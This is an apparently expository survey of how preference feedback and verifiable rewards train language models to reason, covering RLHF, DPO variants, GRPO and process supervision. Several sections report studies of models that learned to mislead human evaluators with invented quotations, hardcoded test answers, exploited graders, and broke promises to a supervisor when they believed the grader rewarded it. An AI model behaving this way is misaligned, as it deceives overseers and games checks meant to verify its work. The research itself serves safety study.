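Shani, Lang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that judging each turn of a conversation separately to get earlier feedback can produce worse labels. In their example, a chatbot that doesn't have enough information to answer well can either answer anyway or ask the user for details. A labeler who sees only these two replies can't tell which is better, because that depends on what the user says next and what the chatbot does with it.

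Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. Answering immediately is right half the time, while asking first and then answering is right nearly every time. A labeler who compares only the first replies may well prefer an immediate answer to a clarifying question. Comparing the finished conversations also lets the labeler see the user's reaction and the final answer. Late feedback usually makes credit harder to assign, but here it also contains information that nobody had at the earlier turn. Similarly, a seller's high opening price can look like a mistake until the sale goes through.

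Shani and colleagues extend Nash learning to this setting. The value of a reply is the probability that the finished conversation will be preferred to one by an opponent policy, minus penalties for drifting from the starting policy. The opponent's conversation starts from the beginning even when the reply comes several turns in, because the goal is to win a comparison of whole conversations. A value function passes the final preference back to individual turns, as it would with a final reward. They prove that a simplified version converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game.

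In one test of the approach, a small language model played a teacher helping a student learn a topic. Training on preferences between whole conversations worked better than training on preferences between single turns. Using the preferences directly also worked better than fitting a reward model to them first. In another test, the model played a car dealer, and the true reward was the sale price. Training on comparisons between finished conversations did about as well as training on the price itself, even though each comparison showed only which conversation was better.

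A language model supplied the preferences in the teaching test, following written criteria for good teaching. People would find such comparisons much harder to make for long tasks. At 131,000 tokens per attempt, a person would have to read two logs of roughly 100,000 words each to compare two software agents once.

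## Reasoning accuracy when the reward is human preference

Perfect credit assignment can't correct for a judge that rewards the wrong thing, because it only credits each step accurately for helping to produce the wrong thing. The judge's effect is easiest to see when the timing of the reward stays fixed, with reward given only at the end, and a person's preference replaces a check of the answer.

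### Karpathy's argument from Go

In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used Go to explain what he thought was wrong with RLHF. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned by playing against itself to maximize its wins, and eventually beat the best human players. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM*, Karpathy imagined training it like a chatbot instead. People would compare board positions and pick the ones they preferred. About 100,000 of these comparisons would train a reward model, and the program would then optimize that model's score.

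Karpathy expected this to fail because the reward model would be a "vibe check" that learns which positions look good to people, and those aren't always the winning ones. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy adds that developers can't run RLHF for long before the model learns to game the reward. He also wrote that nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning for language models in an open domain at scale, since it is hard to define an objective reward for a summary or a joke.

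The Go example replaces the game's result with human judgment and also moves that judgment to mid-game. People who compare positions at that stage have to guess who will win. If they compared finished games and always preferred a win to a loss, their labels would match AlphaGo's reward, which also depended on the result. Karpathy's argument therefore counts against comparisons based on impressions, but not against those based on results.

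Five months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed how much a reward based on results could improve performance in math and programming. Its first model, R1-Zero, trained without human preferences. A program gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

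*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) accepts that such training works but treats gains in "reasoning" as provisional. Accuracy would rise whether the training taught a model new skills or made it choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, and researchers still dispute which of these happens.

### Higher approval without higher accuracy

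*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the reward tracks human approval on tasks with a right answer. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of about 34 tests.

The researchers used PPO to train models of about seven billion parameters with three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model had learned from people's judgments of single answers, and another from pairwise votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, there weren't enough human labels, so the reward was 1 for passing the two simplest tests in the suite. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

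New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had 3 minutes for a reading question and 10 for a program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Reward in training | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of single answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
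| Reading, pairwise votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin flip.

The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They made up statistics and quotations that sounded relevant, and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were harder to read and avoided the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. One such program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the program the model had written before training.

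Only one of the three rewards came from comparisons, so the form of the feedback can't explain the result. The two-test rule was a verifiable reward rather than a learned model, but it checked too little. All three rewards measured what a person would probably accept.

A control experiment supports this interpretation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the same models for true correctness, correctness did rise, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after the other training. On the reading task, the explanations were still often unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them.

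The experiment is old and used small models, and evaluators with more time might catch more errors. But the people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit, so more time may not be enough.

### Why some judging errors matter more than others

A judge who makes mistakes can still train a model to be accurate. Suppose a judge prefers a correct answer to a wrong one with probability $p$, and picks at random when both are correct or both are wrong. If the policy is correct with probability $a$ and its opponent with probability $b$, the policy wins with probability

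$$\frac{1}{2} + \left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)(a - b)$$

For any $p$ above one half, a more accurate policy wins more comparisons. With $p = 0.73$, a policy that improves from 50% to 60% accuracy wins 52.3% of comparisons with its old self. With a perfect judge, it would win 55%. Judging errors weaken the signal, so training needs more data, but the signal still favors correct answers.

Suppose that a confident style with invented quotations wins an extra 10% of comparisons, whether or not the answer is correct. Adopting the style then raises the policy's win rate more than four times as much as the ten-point gain in accuracy does, and it is probably much easier to learn. So the outcome of training depends less on the judge's error rate than on whether the policy can cause the errors.

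### Comparisons built from checked answers

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, kept the comparisons and replaced the human judge with an answer key. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current model wrote 30 solutions to each problem.
2. A program compared each final answer with the known one.
3. The researchers formed ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution as the winner and a wrong one as the loser.
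4. They trained the model on these pairs with a modified version of DPO, and the new model started the next round.

The accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on grade-school math (GSM8K) rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and to 81.6% after four. On the harder MATH benchmark, it rose from 12.5% to 20.8%.

Correct labels alone didn't produce this gain. Ordinary DPO on the same first-round pairs reached only 61.8%, less than the 65.2% from simply imitating the correct solutions. Ordinary DPO had lowered the probability of the correct solutions along with the wrong ones, as its loss allows. Pang and colleagues prevented this by adding a term that rewards the model for giving the winning solution a high probability:

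$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|}$$

Here $|y_c|$ is the length of the winning solution and $\alpha$ is the weight of the new term, which is set to 1. A second round of training, with fresh solutions from the updated model, also helped, raising accuracy to 78.0%. Using twice as many pairs in the first round raised it only to 74.8%.

Llama 2 is out of date, and most developers now apply reinforcement learning directly to checked answers. The method is still around, and *LegalDrill* (2026), which trains small models in legal reasoning, cites several of its successors. Pairwise preferences can still train reasoning well when an accurate check decides which answer wins.

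Repeated training rounds amplify whatever traits the preference labels reward. *AIPO* (2024) ran a similar loop on synthetic preference pairs for general alignment. More rounds improved the scores but also made the answers much longer, which can eventually lower quality and stop progress.

### Preferences first, then checks

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes a family of open models trained first on preference data with DPO, then with PPO on about 30,000 prompts with checkable results. The PPO stage, which the developers named *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Half of the prompts were math problems, and the other half had instructions that a program could check.

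| Benchmark | 8 billion parameters, before → after checks | 70 billion parameters, before → after checks |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 33.5 → 34.5 | 49.6 → 49.8 |
| Safety | 87.2 → 85.5 | 89.0 → 88.3 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 64.4 → 64.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 |

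The gains are small and mostly in the skills that the checks covered. They may also be slightly overstated, since the developers picked the final version of the smaller model by its results on MATH and IFEval.

In a side experiment that is more informative about preferences, the developers added a preference-trained reward model's score to the check, and the language model did worse on GSM8K than with the check alone. Yet a preference-trained reward model was the best starting point for PPO's value network. The difference makes sense because a value network only predicts the reward, so training on checked answers can correct its errors, whereas an error in the reward itself becomes part of the training goal.

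### How DeepSeek-R1 limited preference rewards

R1-Zero solved problems well, but its answers were unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, in stages. R1 first imitated a few thousand readable examples, then trained on checked answers, then imitated about 800,000 examples of reasoning and general writing. The final stage combined verifiable rewards with reward models.

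DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps. With more steps, the policy began to exploit the helpfulness reward model, and its reward rose while its results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. R1-Zero had trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps. This fits Karpathy's claim that training on a reward model can't run for long.

DeepSeek also showed the helpfulness model only the final summary of each answer, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning. It trained the model on 66,000 pairs, balanced so that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths. The "human preferences" in these pairs were estimates of what people would like, made by DeepSeek's own V3 model, which judged each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled. DeepSeek discarded pairs with close scores.

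| Stage | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, checks only | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 |
| R1 after the readable examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 |
| After training on checked answers | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 |
| After the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 |
| After the final stage, with both rewards | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 |

Rewards based on checked answers raised AIME accuracy by 15 points but the chat score, AlpacaEval 2, by only about 6. The final stage raised the chat score more than AIME accuracy, which suggests that each reward mainly improved what it measured. However, that stage used both rewards, and the table doesn't show their separate effects. A language model also judges AlpacaEval 2, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write what language models rate highly.

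R1's scores are no longer impressive, but its order of training is still in use. Zeng and colleagues also describe verifiable rewards as the way to build reasoning, with preference learning at the end to improve the language.

### Answers that are hard to check

A check can also be wrong. Rule-based checkers often reject a correct formula because it looks different from the one in the answer key. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compared such a checker with a reward model for math, on answers that are hard to verify:

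| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 68.4% | 0% | 83.7% |
| Reward model, lenient threshold | 84.2% | 33.5% | 75.6% |
| Reward model, strict threshold | 73.8% | 23.9% | 74.9% |

The reward model accepts more of the correct answers, which is valuable when they are rare, but that is also when its mistakes matter most. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, then at these error rates the lenient reward model correctly accepts 8.4% of the model's answers and wrongly accepts another 30%. This means 78% of the accepted answers are wrong, whereas every answer the rule-based checker accepts is correct. *Hybrid Reinforcement* concludes that neither the reward model nor the checker is sufficient alone.

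A capable language model can do better than both if it is given the correct answer. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained the same four-billion-parameter model with three verifiers that compare an answer with a reference solution. One set of problems had mostly numerical answers, and the other required complicated objects such as matrices and piecewise functions. The table gives the model's average score on a range of benchmarks after training. Its average before training was 13.3.

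| Verifier | Trained on simple answers | Trained on complicated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Small model built for verification | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| General model with 120 billion parameters | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier hardly mattered when answers were simple. When they were complicated, training with the small verifier left the model worse than before, even though that verifier had agreed with human labels on 83% of a set of disputed answers. A developer should therefore test the trained policy as well as measure the verifier's agreement rate.

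Aggarwal and colleagues also compared three whole training recipes. One used a reward model trained on human preferences, one used rules, and one used a language model judge that reasons about several answers and then compares them. The judge produced better policies than either alternative on math and physics problems, including those that are easy to check. The best reward was again a comparison, but the judge had first been trained with verifiable rewards. Training the judge on the policy's own answers worked better than prompting a larger model to judge.

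### Policies can game checks too

A check is hard to game only if passing it means that the task is done. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a simple task in which wrong answers can pass. The model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, but the verifier checks only the last pair. If every digit is a 1 or a 2, a random guess passes one time in 4 but is completely correct only one time in 4,096, so 1,023 wrong answers earn the same reward as the correct one.

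Similar gaps exist in real programming tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that some models learned to cheat under verifiable rewards, and that the habit carried over to other programming benchmarks, though less often to the harder one. For *X-Coder* (2026), researchers read 700 attempts at contest problems by a model trained on test results. In 60 of them, the program contained memorized sample answers or a fixed guess. Hidden tests caught nearly all of these: 59 of the 60 failed every one. The tests that a policy can't see therefore do much of the work of keeping a programming reward honest. (A correct final answer can also rest on unsound steps, which is a separate problem.)

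### Tasks with no check

However, most of what people ask of a language model has no correct answer to check against, so Karpathy's question about summaries and jokes is still open. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task verifiable whenever possible, but accepts that this mostly can't be done for open-ended helpfulness.

The usual compromise is to split a vague judgment into narrower ones. In *AutoRule* (2025), a language model derives a list of rules from preference data, and a judge model marks each rule as satisfied or not. With $K$ rules and marks $s_i$ of 0 or 1, the reward is the share of rules satisfied plus the score of an ordinary reward model, minus the usual drift penalty:

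$$r_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i + r_\theta(x, y) - \beta_{\text{KL}}\,\text{KL}$$

Yes-or-no questions are meant to leave the judge less room for error than a general score does. However, the rules can change the total by at most 1. If the reward model's scores for two answers differ by 3, the higher-scored answer still gets the higher total even if it breaks every rule, so the method still depends on the reward model being roughly right.

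*Rubrics* work similarly. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model, called the verifier, decides which ones an answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested how much the verifier's quality matters for medical and scientific questions. The researchers trained one policy with a weak verifier, which agreed with a panel of reference models on 76–82% of judgments, and another with a strong verifier, which agreed on 92%.

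The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at a score of 0.293 after 200 steps. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. The panel still rejected 15–21% of the criteria newly credited to the strong-verifier policy in medicine, and 19–28% in science. These shares didn't grow during training, which is encouraging. But the panel consisted of judges too, so any mistake its members shared with the verifier would count as an improvement.

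Rubrics and trained judges therefore allow longer and safer training than general impressions, and Aggarwal and colleagues' results suggest that they can outperform ordinary preference models. They work best when a criterion has a factual answer, such as whether a reply mentions a drug's main side effect. A criterion like "explains clearly" has the same problem as a general impression, on a smaller scale.

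### Learning to side with the grader

A policy can exploit a grader's errors without any concept of a grader. A model might also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

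The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated what the grader rewards from what users prefer by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite style, while the other copy's documents said the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, they will write code in opposite styles.

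The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers and the law. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents. The trend was strong on some tests and weak or uncertain on others.

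In one honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its task without that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
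| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing, so that claim didn't make it less honest. The claim that the grader rewards honesty did change its behavior, which suggests that its honesty depended on what it thought would earn a reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

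These findings concern reinforcement learning in general, not human preferences in particular. The grader in the documents scored code automatically, as in training with verifiable rewards, and Højmark and colleagues didn't compare models trained on checks with models trained on preferences. They expect reward-seeking under almost any reward, because working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that succeeds in many different tasks. Replacing a labeler with an answer key makes the reward more accurate, but a model can still learn to pursue an accurate reward for its own sake.

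## Checking the steps when only the end was judged

Even a perfect check of the final answer doesn't test the reasoning that led to it. In one problem, four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit, and the task is to find the smallest number of weighings on a balance that will identify it. A language model began by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Those sides would be unequal even if every coin were genuine, so the model's conclusions from that weighing didn't follow. It still gave the correct answer, two, which earns full reward from a checker. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Beyond Correctness*. They also had the language model Claude examine 2,000 solutions by a small Qwen model, and it found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with correct answers.

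### How to measure soundness

The oldest measure is the *trace error rate*, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had people mark the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that was false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The raters often disagreed. For one model, both raters found a mistake in 7.9% of the solutions, and at least one rater did in 31.7%. The reported rate, 19.8%, is the average of these two figures.

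The trace error rate also depends on which problems a model can solve. Suppose a model makes a wrong step in 2% of its correct solutions to easy problems and 20% of those to hard ones. If it goes from solving only easy problems to solving equal numbers of both, its trace error rate rises from 2% to 11%, even though its reasoning hasn't become worse on either kind.

*CoT-Pass@K* avoids this problem by requiring a sound chain of reasoning and a correct answer together. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. If a model makes $G$ attempts at a problem and $D$ of them have both a sound chain and a correct answer, then

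$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

This is the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts, drawn at random from the $G$, has both a correct answer and a sound chain. The older measure Pass@K uses the same formula but counts every correct answer. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts have the correct answer and only one of those has a sound chain. Pass@4 is then 73%, but CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

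People can't read thousands of long solutions, so a language model usually grades them. Wen, Liu and colleagues had a DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters grade each chain several times. They reported results under three rules, which required at least one approval, a majority or unanimous approval. Repeated grading doesn't help with a mistake that the grader always misses, and false approvals add up when $K$ is large. If a model reaches the correct answer by flawed reasoning in 5% of attempts and the grader approves a tenth of those, there is a 99% chance that at least one flawed chain will pass in 1,024 attempts.

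In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Xie, Zhao and colleagues had a language model grade every step of about 1,000 solutions. In the 388 solutions with correct answers, only 18% of the steps were wrong, but half of the solutions (194) contained at least one wrong step.

Their figures also give a rough idea of how often the grader missed mistakes. In 18 solutions, it approved every step even though the final answer was wrong. A wrong answer normally means that a step was wrong, unless the solution was incomplete or the answer key was mistaken. In a separate test on 30 competition problems, the grader approved every step in eight of the untrained model's solutions, and four of those had wrong answers.

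Formal proof checkers are a more reliable source of step labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, to train a verifier that reads ordinary language. Lean can check only the formal version of a step, so an error in translation can still produce a wrong label.

### The 2022 experiment on grade-school math

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first broad comparison of outcome and process supervision on a language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. One version of the model learned from final answers. Starting from five worked examples, it wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the correct answer, and repeated the process. Another version learned to imitate human-written solutions, which the researchers counted as process supervision.

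At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions and chose one, either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model. In the table, the low end of each range includes only mistakes that both raters found, and the high end includes mistakes that at least one rater found.

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
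| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |

Training on final answers gave nearly the same accuracy as imitating human solutions, with one to four tokens of labeling per question instead of hundreds. But when the model trained on final answers was correct, its steps were more often flawed.

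One of those flawed solutions was to a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model multiplied to get six masks, wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and then doubled the number to get the correct total for two days. The arithmetic is right but the sentence is nonsense, so two raters could easily disagree about whether the step is correct.

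The outcome reward model's performance is the most surprising result in the table. It was trained only to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be correct. Yet its predictions matched human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, and the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer. When this model supplied the reward in place of a direct answer check, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. But when an error counted only if both raters found a mistake, the rate rose from 2.1% to 2.6%.

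### Lightman's comparison of reward models

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems, but in a different kind of test. A fixed model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem in the MATH dataset, and each of two reward models picked the solution it scored highest. One reward model had learned from final answers, and the other from about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. The second model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct.

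The process reward model picked a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and math exams, it did so for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

These two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller, controlled test. They trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using their large process reward model in place of human labelers. One kind received a label from the large model for each step, another received a single label from it for each solution, and a third received a single label based on whether the final answer was correct. Labels for each step worked best. A single label from the large model worked better than the answer check, because the large model could mark a solution as wrong when bad reasoning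 had led to a correct answer.

The researchers never trained the generator on the reward models' scores, and they graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so the experiment doesn't show that step labels teach a model to reason more soundly. It also doesn't test whether a policy would learn to exploit the scorer, as some policies trained on step scores have, because the reward models only picked solutions from a fixed set.

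### Why rewarding answers can improve the steps

Models trained on checked answers usually beat their base models when each gets one attempt per problem. With hundreds of attempts, the base model often catches up, and some researchers conclude that training only makes solutions the base model could already produce more likely. Wen, Liu and colleagues reply that the base model reaches many of its correct answers through bad reasoning.

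Their theoretical argument is short. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with a sound chain, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound chain gives the correct answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for an unsound one. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\hat A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{unsound}} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training favors sound chains on average. With $p = 0.3$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the average advantage is about +1.00 for sound chains and −0.43 for unsound ones.

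These averages can hide an unsound shortcut that reliably gives correct answers. In the same example, every correct answer gets an advantage of +1.20, however the model reached it. A rare unsound method that gives the correct answer 95% of the time would have an average advantage of +1.10, which is higher than that of sound reasoning. Training on answers favors the method that most reliably gets them right, which is sound reasoning only if no shortcut is more reliable. Wen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail when a bias from pretraining produces correct answers.

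They tested the argument on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, before and after training on checked answers. On two years of AIME competition problems, the trained model kept its lead in CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, which the base model could already solve in a few attempts, and there was no gain on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. False approvals probably don't explain the lead on AIME, since they would mostly help a model with many lucky answers. But a grader biased toward long, explicit solutions could explain part of it, because a chain had to be complete as well as accurate to count as sound.

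The researchers also repeated the training themselves and tracked the chains throughout. Among correct answers, the share with sound chains rose from the first training steps. But after 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, and a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning. GRPO can't fix such flaws once every attempt at a question succeeds, because all the advantages are zero.

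The figures from Ye and colleagues show a similar pattern. Claude found flaws in 26% of the base model's correct answers, but in 8% of those from a model trained with GRPO on answers alone. The comparison is rough because the second figure comes from a separate set of test problems.

### New strategies in a fully checkable task

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial task in which a program can check every step with certainty, which nobody can do in ordinary language. Each symbol can expand into a string of other symbols, and that string can contract back into the symbol. The model receives a long string and has to contract it to a single symbol. It is rewarded only for ending on the right symbol in the right format.

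Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would exceed the 256-token limit, so the model has to find shortcuts. Suppose "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a". Rewriting "bae" directly as "a" is then a valid shortcut, because it combines two permitted steps. A rewrite that no combination of rules allows is invalid, but the model still gets the reward if it ends on the right symbol.

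The model trained with GRPO learned many valid shortcuts and rarely produced invalid ones. A model trained only to imitate successful attempts improved faster at first but then leveled off, and it produced many more invalid rewrites. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, while the GRPO-trained model often succeeded within 16.

The two methods differ in how they treat failures. For any feature of a solution, such as a particular rewrite, the push from GRPO is proportional to

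$$\frac{k^+}{n^+} - \frac{k^-}{n^-}$$

where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of successful and failed attempts at the same problem, and $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the numbers of each that contain the feature. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. An invalid rewrite appears in one of the two successes and in five of the six failures. The difference is 0.50 − 0.83 = −0.33, so GRPO makes the rewrite less likely. The imitation method discards the failures and copies the rewrite along with the rest of the successful solution.

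Uesato and colleagues' 2022 training on final answers also imitated successful solutions and discarded the failures, which may partly explain its high trace error. GRPO compares successes with failures, but it would still strengthen an invalid shortcut if that shortcut were more common among successes.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to simplify Boolean circuits. After training, the model found valid shortcuts within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before.

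### How easy problems lead to harder ones

A reward for the final answer gives almost no guidance if the model never succeeds. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how training gets past this barrier. In the paper's task, a small network applies a list of operations in order and reports the result. It can already carry out each operation perfectly and has to learn only which one comes next.

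Huang and colleagues prove that the network can learn short lists from final rewards. Beyond a critical length, the gradient at the start of training becomes exponentially small, much as random guessing fails when only a flawless attempt counts. Training on a mix of lengths solves the problem. What the network learns on short lists lets it succeed occasionally on slightly longer ones, and it then learns from those successes. They call this an *implicit curriculum* because nobody arranges the problems in order. If the next length is much longer than the last, progress stops for a long time and then jumps. They saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths.

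The theory assumes there are almost no shortcuts, so it doesn't establish that final rewards select sound reasoning. It assumes that applying the operations in the wrong order, or repeating one, almost never gives the correct result. In the notation of the earlier theorem, $\beta$ is close to zero from the start.

### Where the written reasoning doesn't matter

A chain of reasoning can also be accurate without affecting the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures to detect this.

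The test for *causal importance* cuts the chain off after each token, makes the model answer immediately, and measures how much the probability of its original answer differs from that with the full chain. If the average difference is close to zero, the model's answer was effectively fixed before it began to reason. The test for *sufficiency* removes the answer from the chain and has a second model infer it from the rest, once with the question and once without. The chain is sufficient if both attempts give the same answer. This test is lenient, since matching answers can both be wrong.

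A Qwen model with three billion parameters was trained on 40 puzzle-like tasks, with rewards based on its answers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

The researchers then trained models to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended low, these models did about 5 points better on average than the ones that reasoned. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the models that reasoned did 18 points better. Answer rewards therefore seem to improve the written reasoning mainly when the model needs it to find the answer. A low score shows that the reasoning is a poor guide to how the model chose its answer, but the reasoning may still be correct.

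The problem was fairly easy to fix. On eight tasks with very low scores, imitation before reinforcement learning, using just 64 worked solutions from a stronger model, raised causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4 by the end of training, and sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Adding either measure to the reward also helped, without lowering accuracy. A model could raise its sufficiency reward simply by repeating the question in its reasoning, but a stricter measure that removed such repetition still improved.

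Other work finds limits in what answer rewards change. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), a grading model rated the reasoning behind correct answers lower on problems that the model being trained had rarely solved before training. On one group of hard problems, the ratings improved little during training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training on checked answers changes what a model writes but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

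But a flaw that earns a reward doesn't necessarily spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose tests accept certain wrong programs every time. One audit of two public benchmarks had found that the tests accepted at least one wrong solution in 25–28.5% of the tasks examined. Yet the share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed flat during training, and the model still improved.

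### Adding step checks to training

Ye and colleagues use step scores to choose training examples, without changing the reward. The policy generates more solutions to each problem than training will use, and a process reward model scores their steps. The method keeps the solutions with correct answers that have the highest average step scores. It fills the rest of the training set with solutions that have wrong answers, choosing either a random selection or the lowest-scoring ones, and keeps the two groups as equal in size as possible.

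| Training method (average accuracy, %) | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only (GRPO) | 37.2 | 49.9 | 23.6 |
| Step scores added to the reward | 35.3 | 47.3 | 15.7 |
| Filter correct answers only | 40.2 | 50.6 | 25.4 |
| Filter correct and wrong answers | 39.6 | 51.7 | 22.7 |

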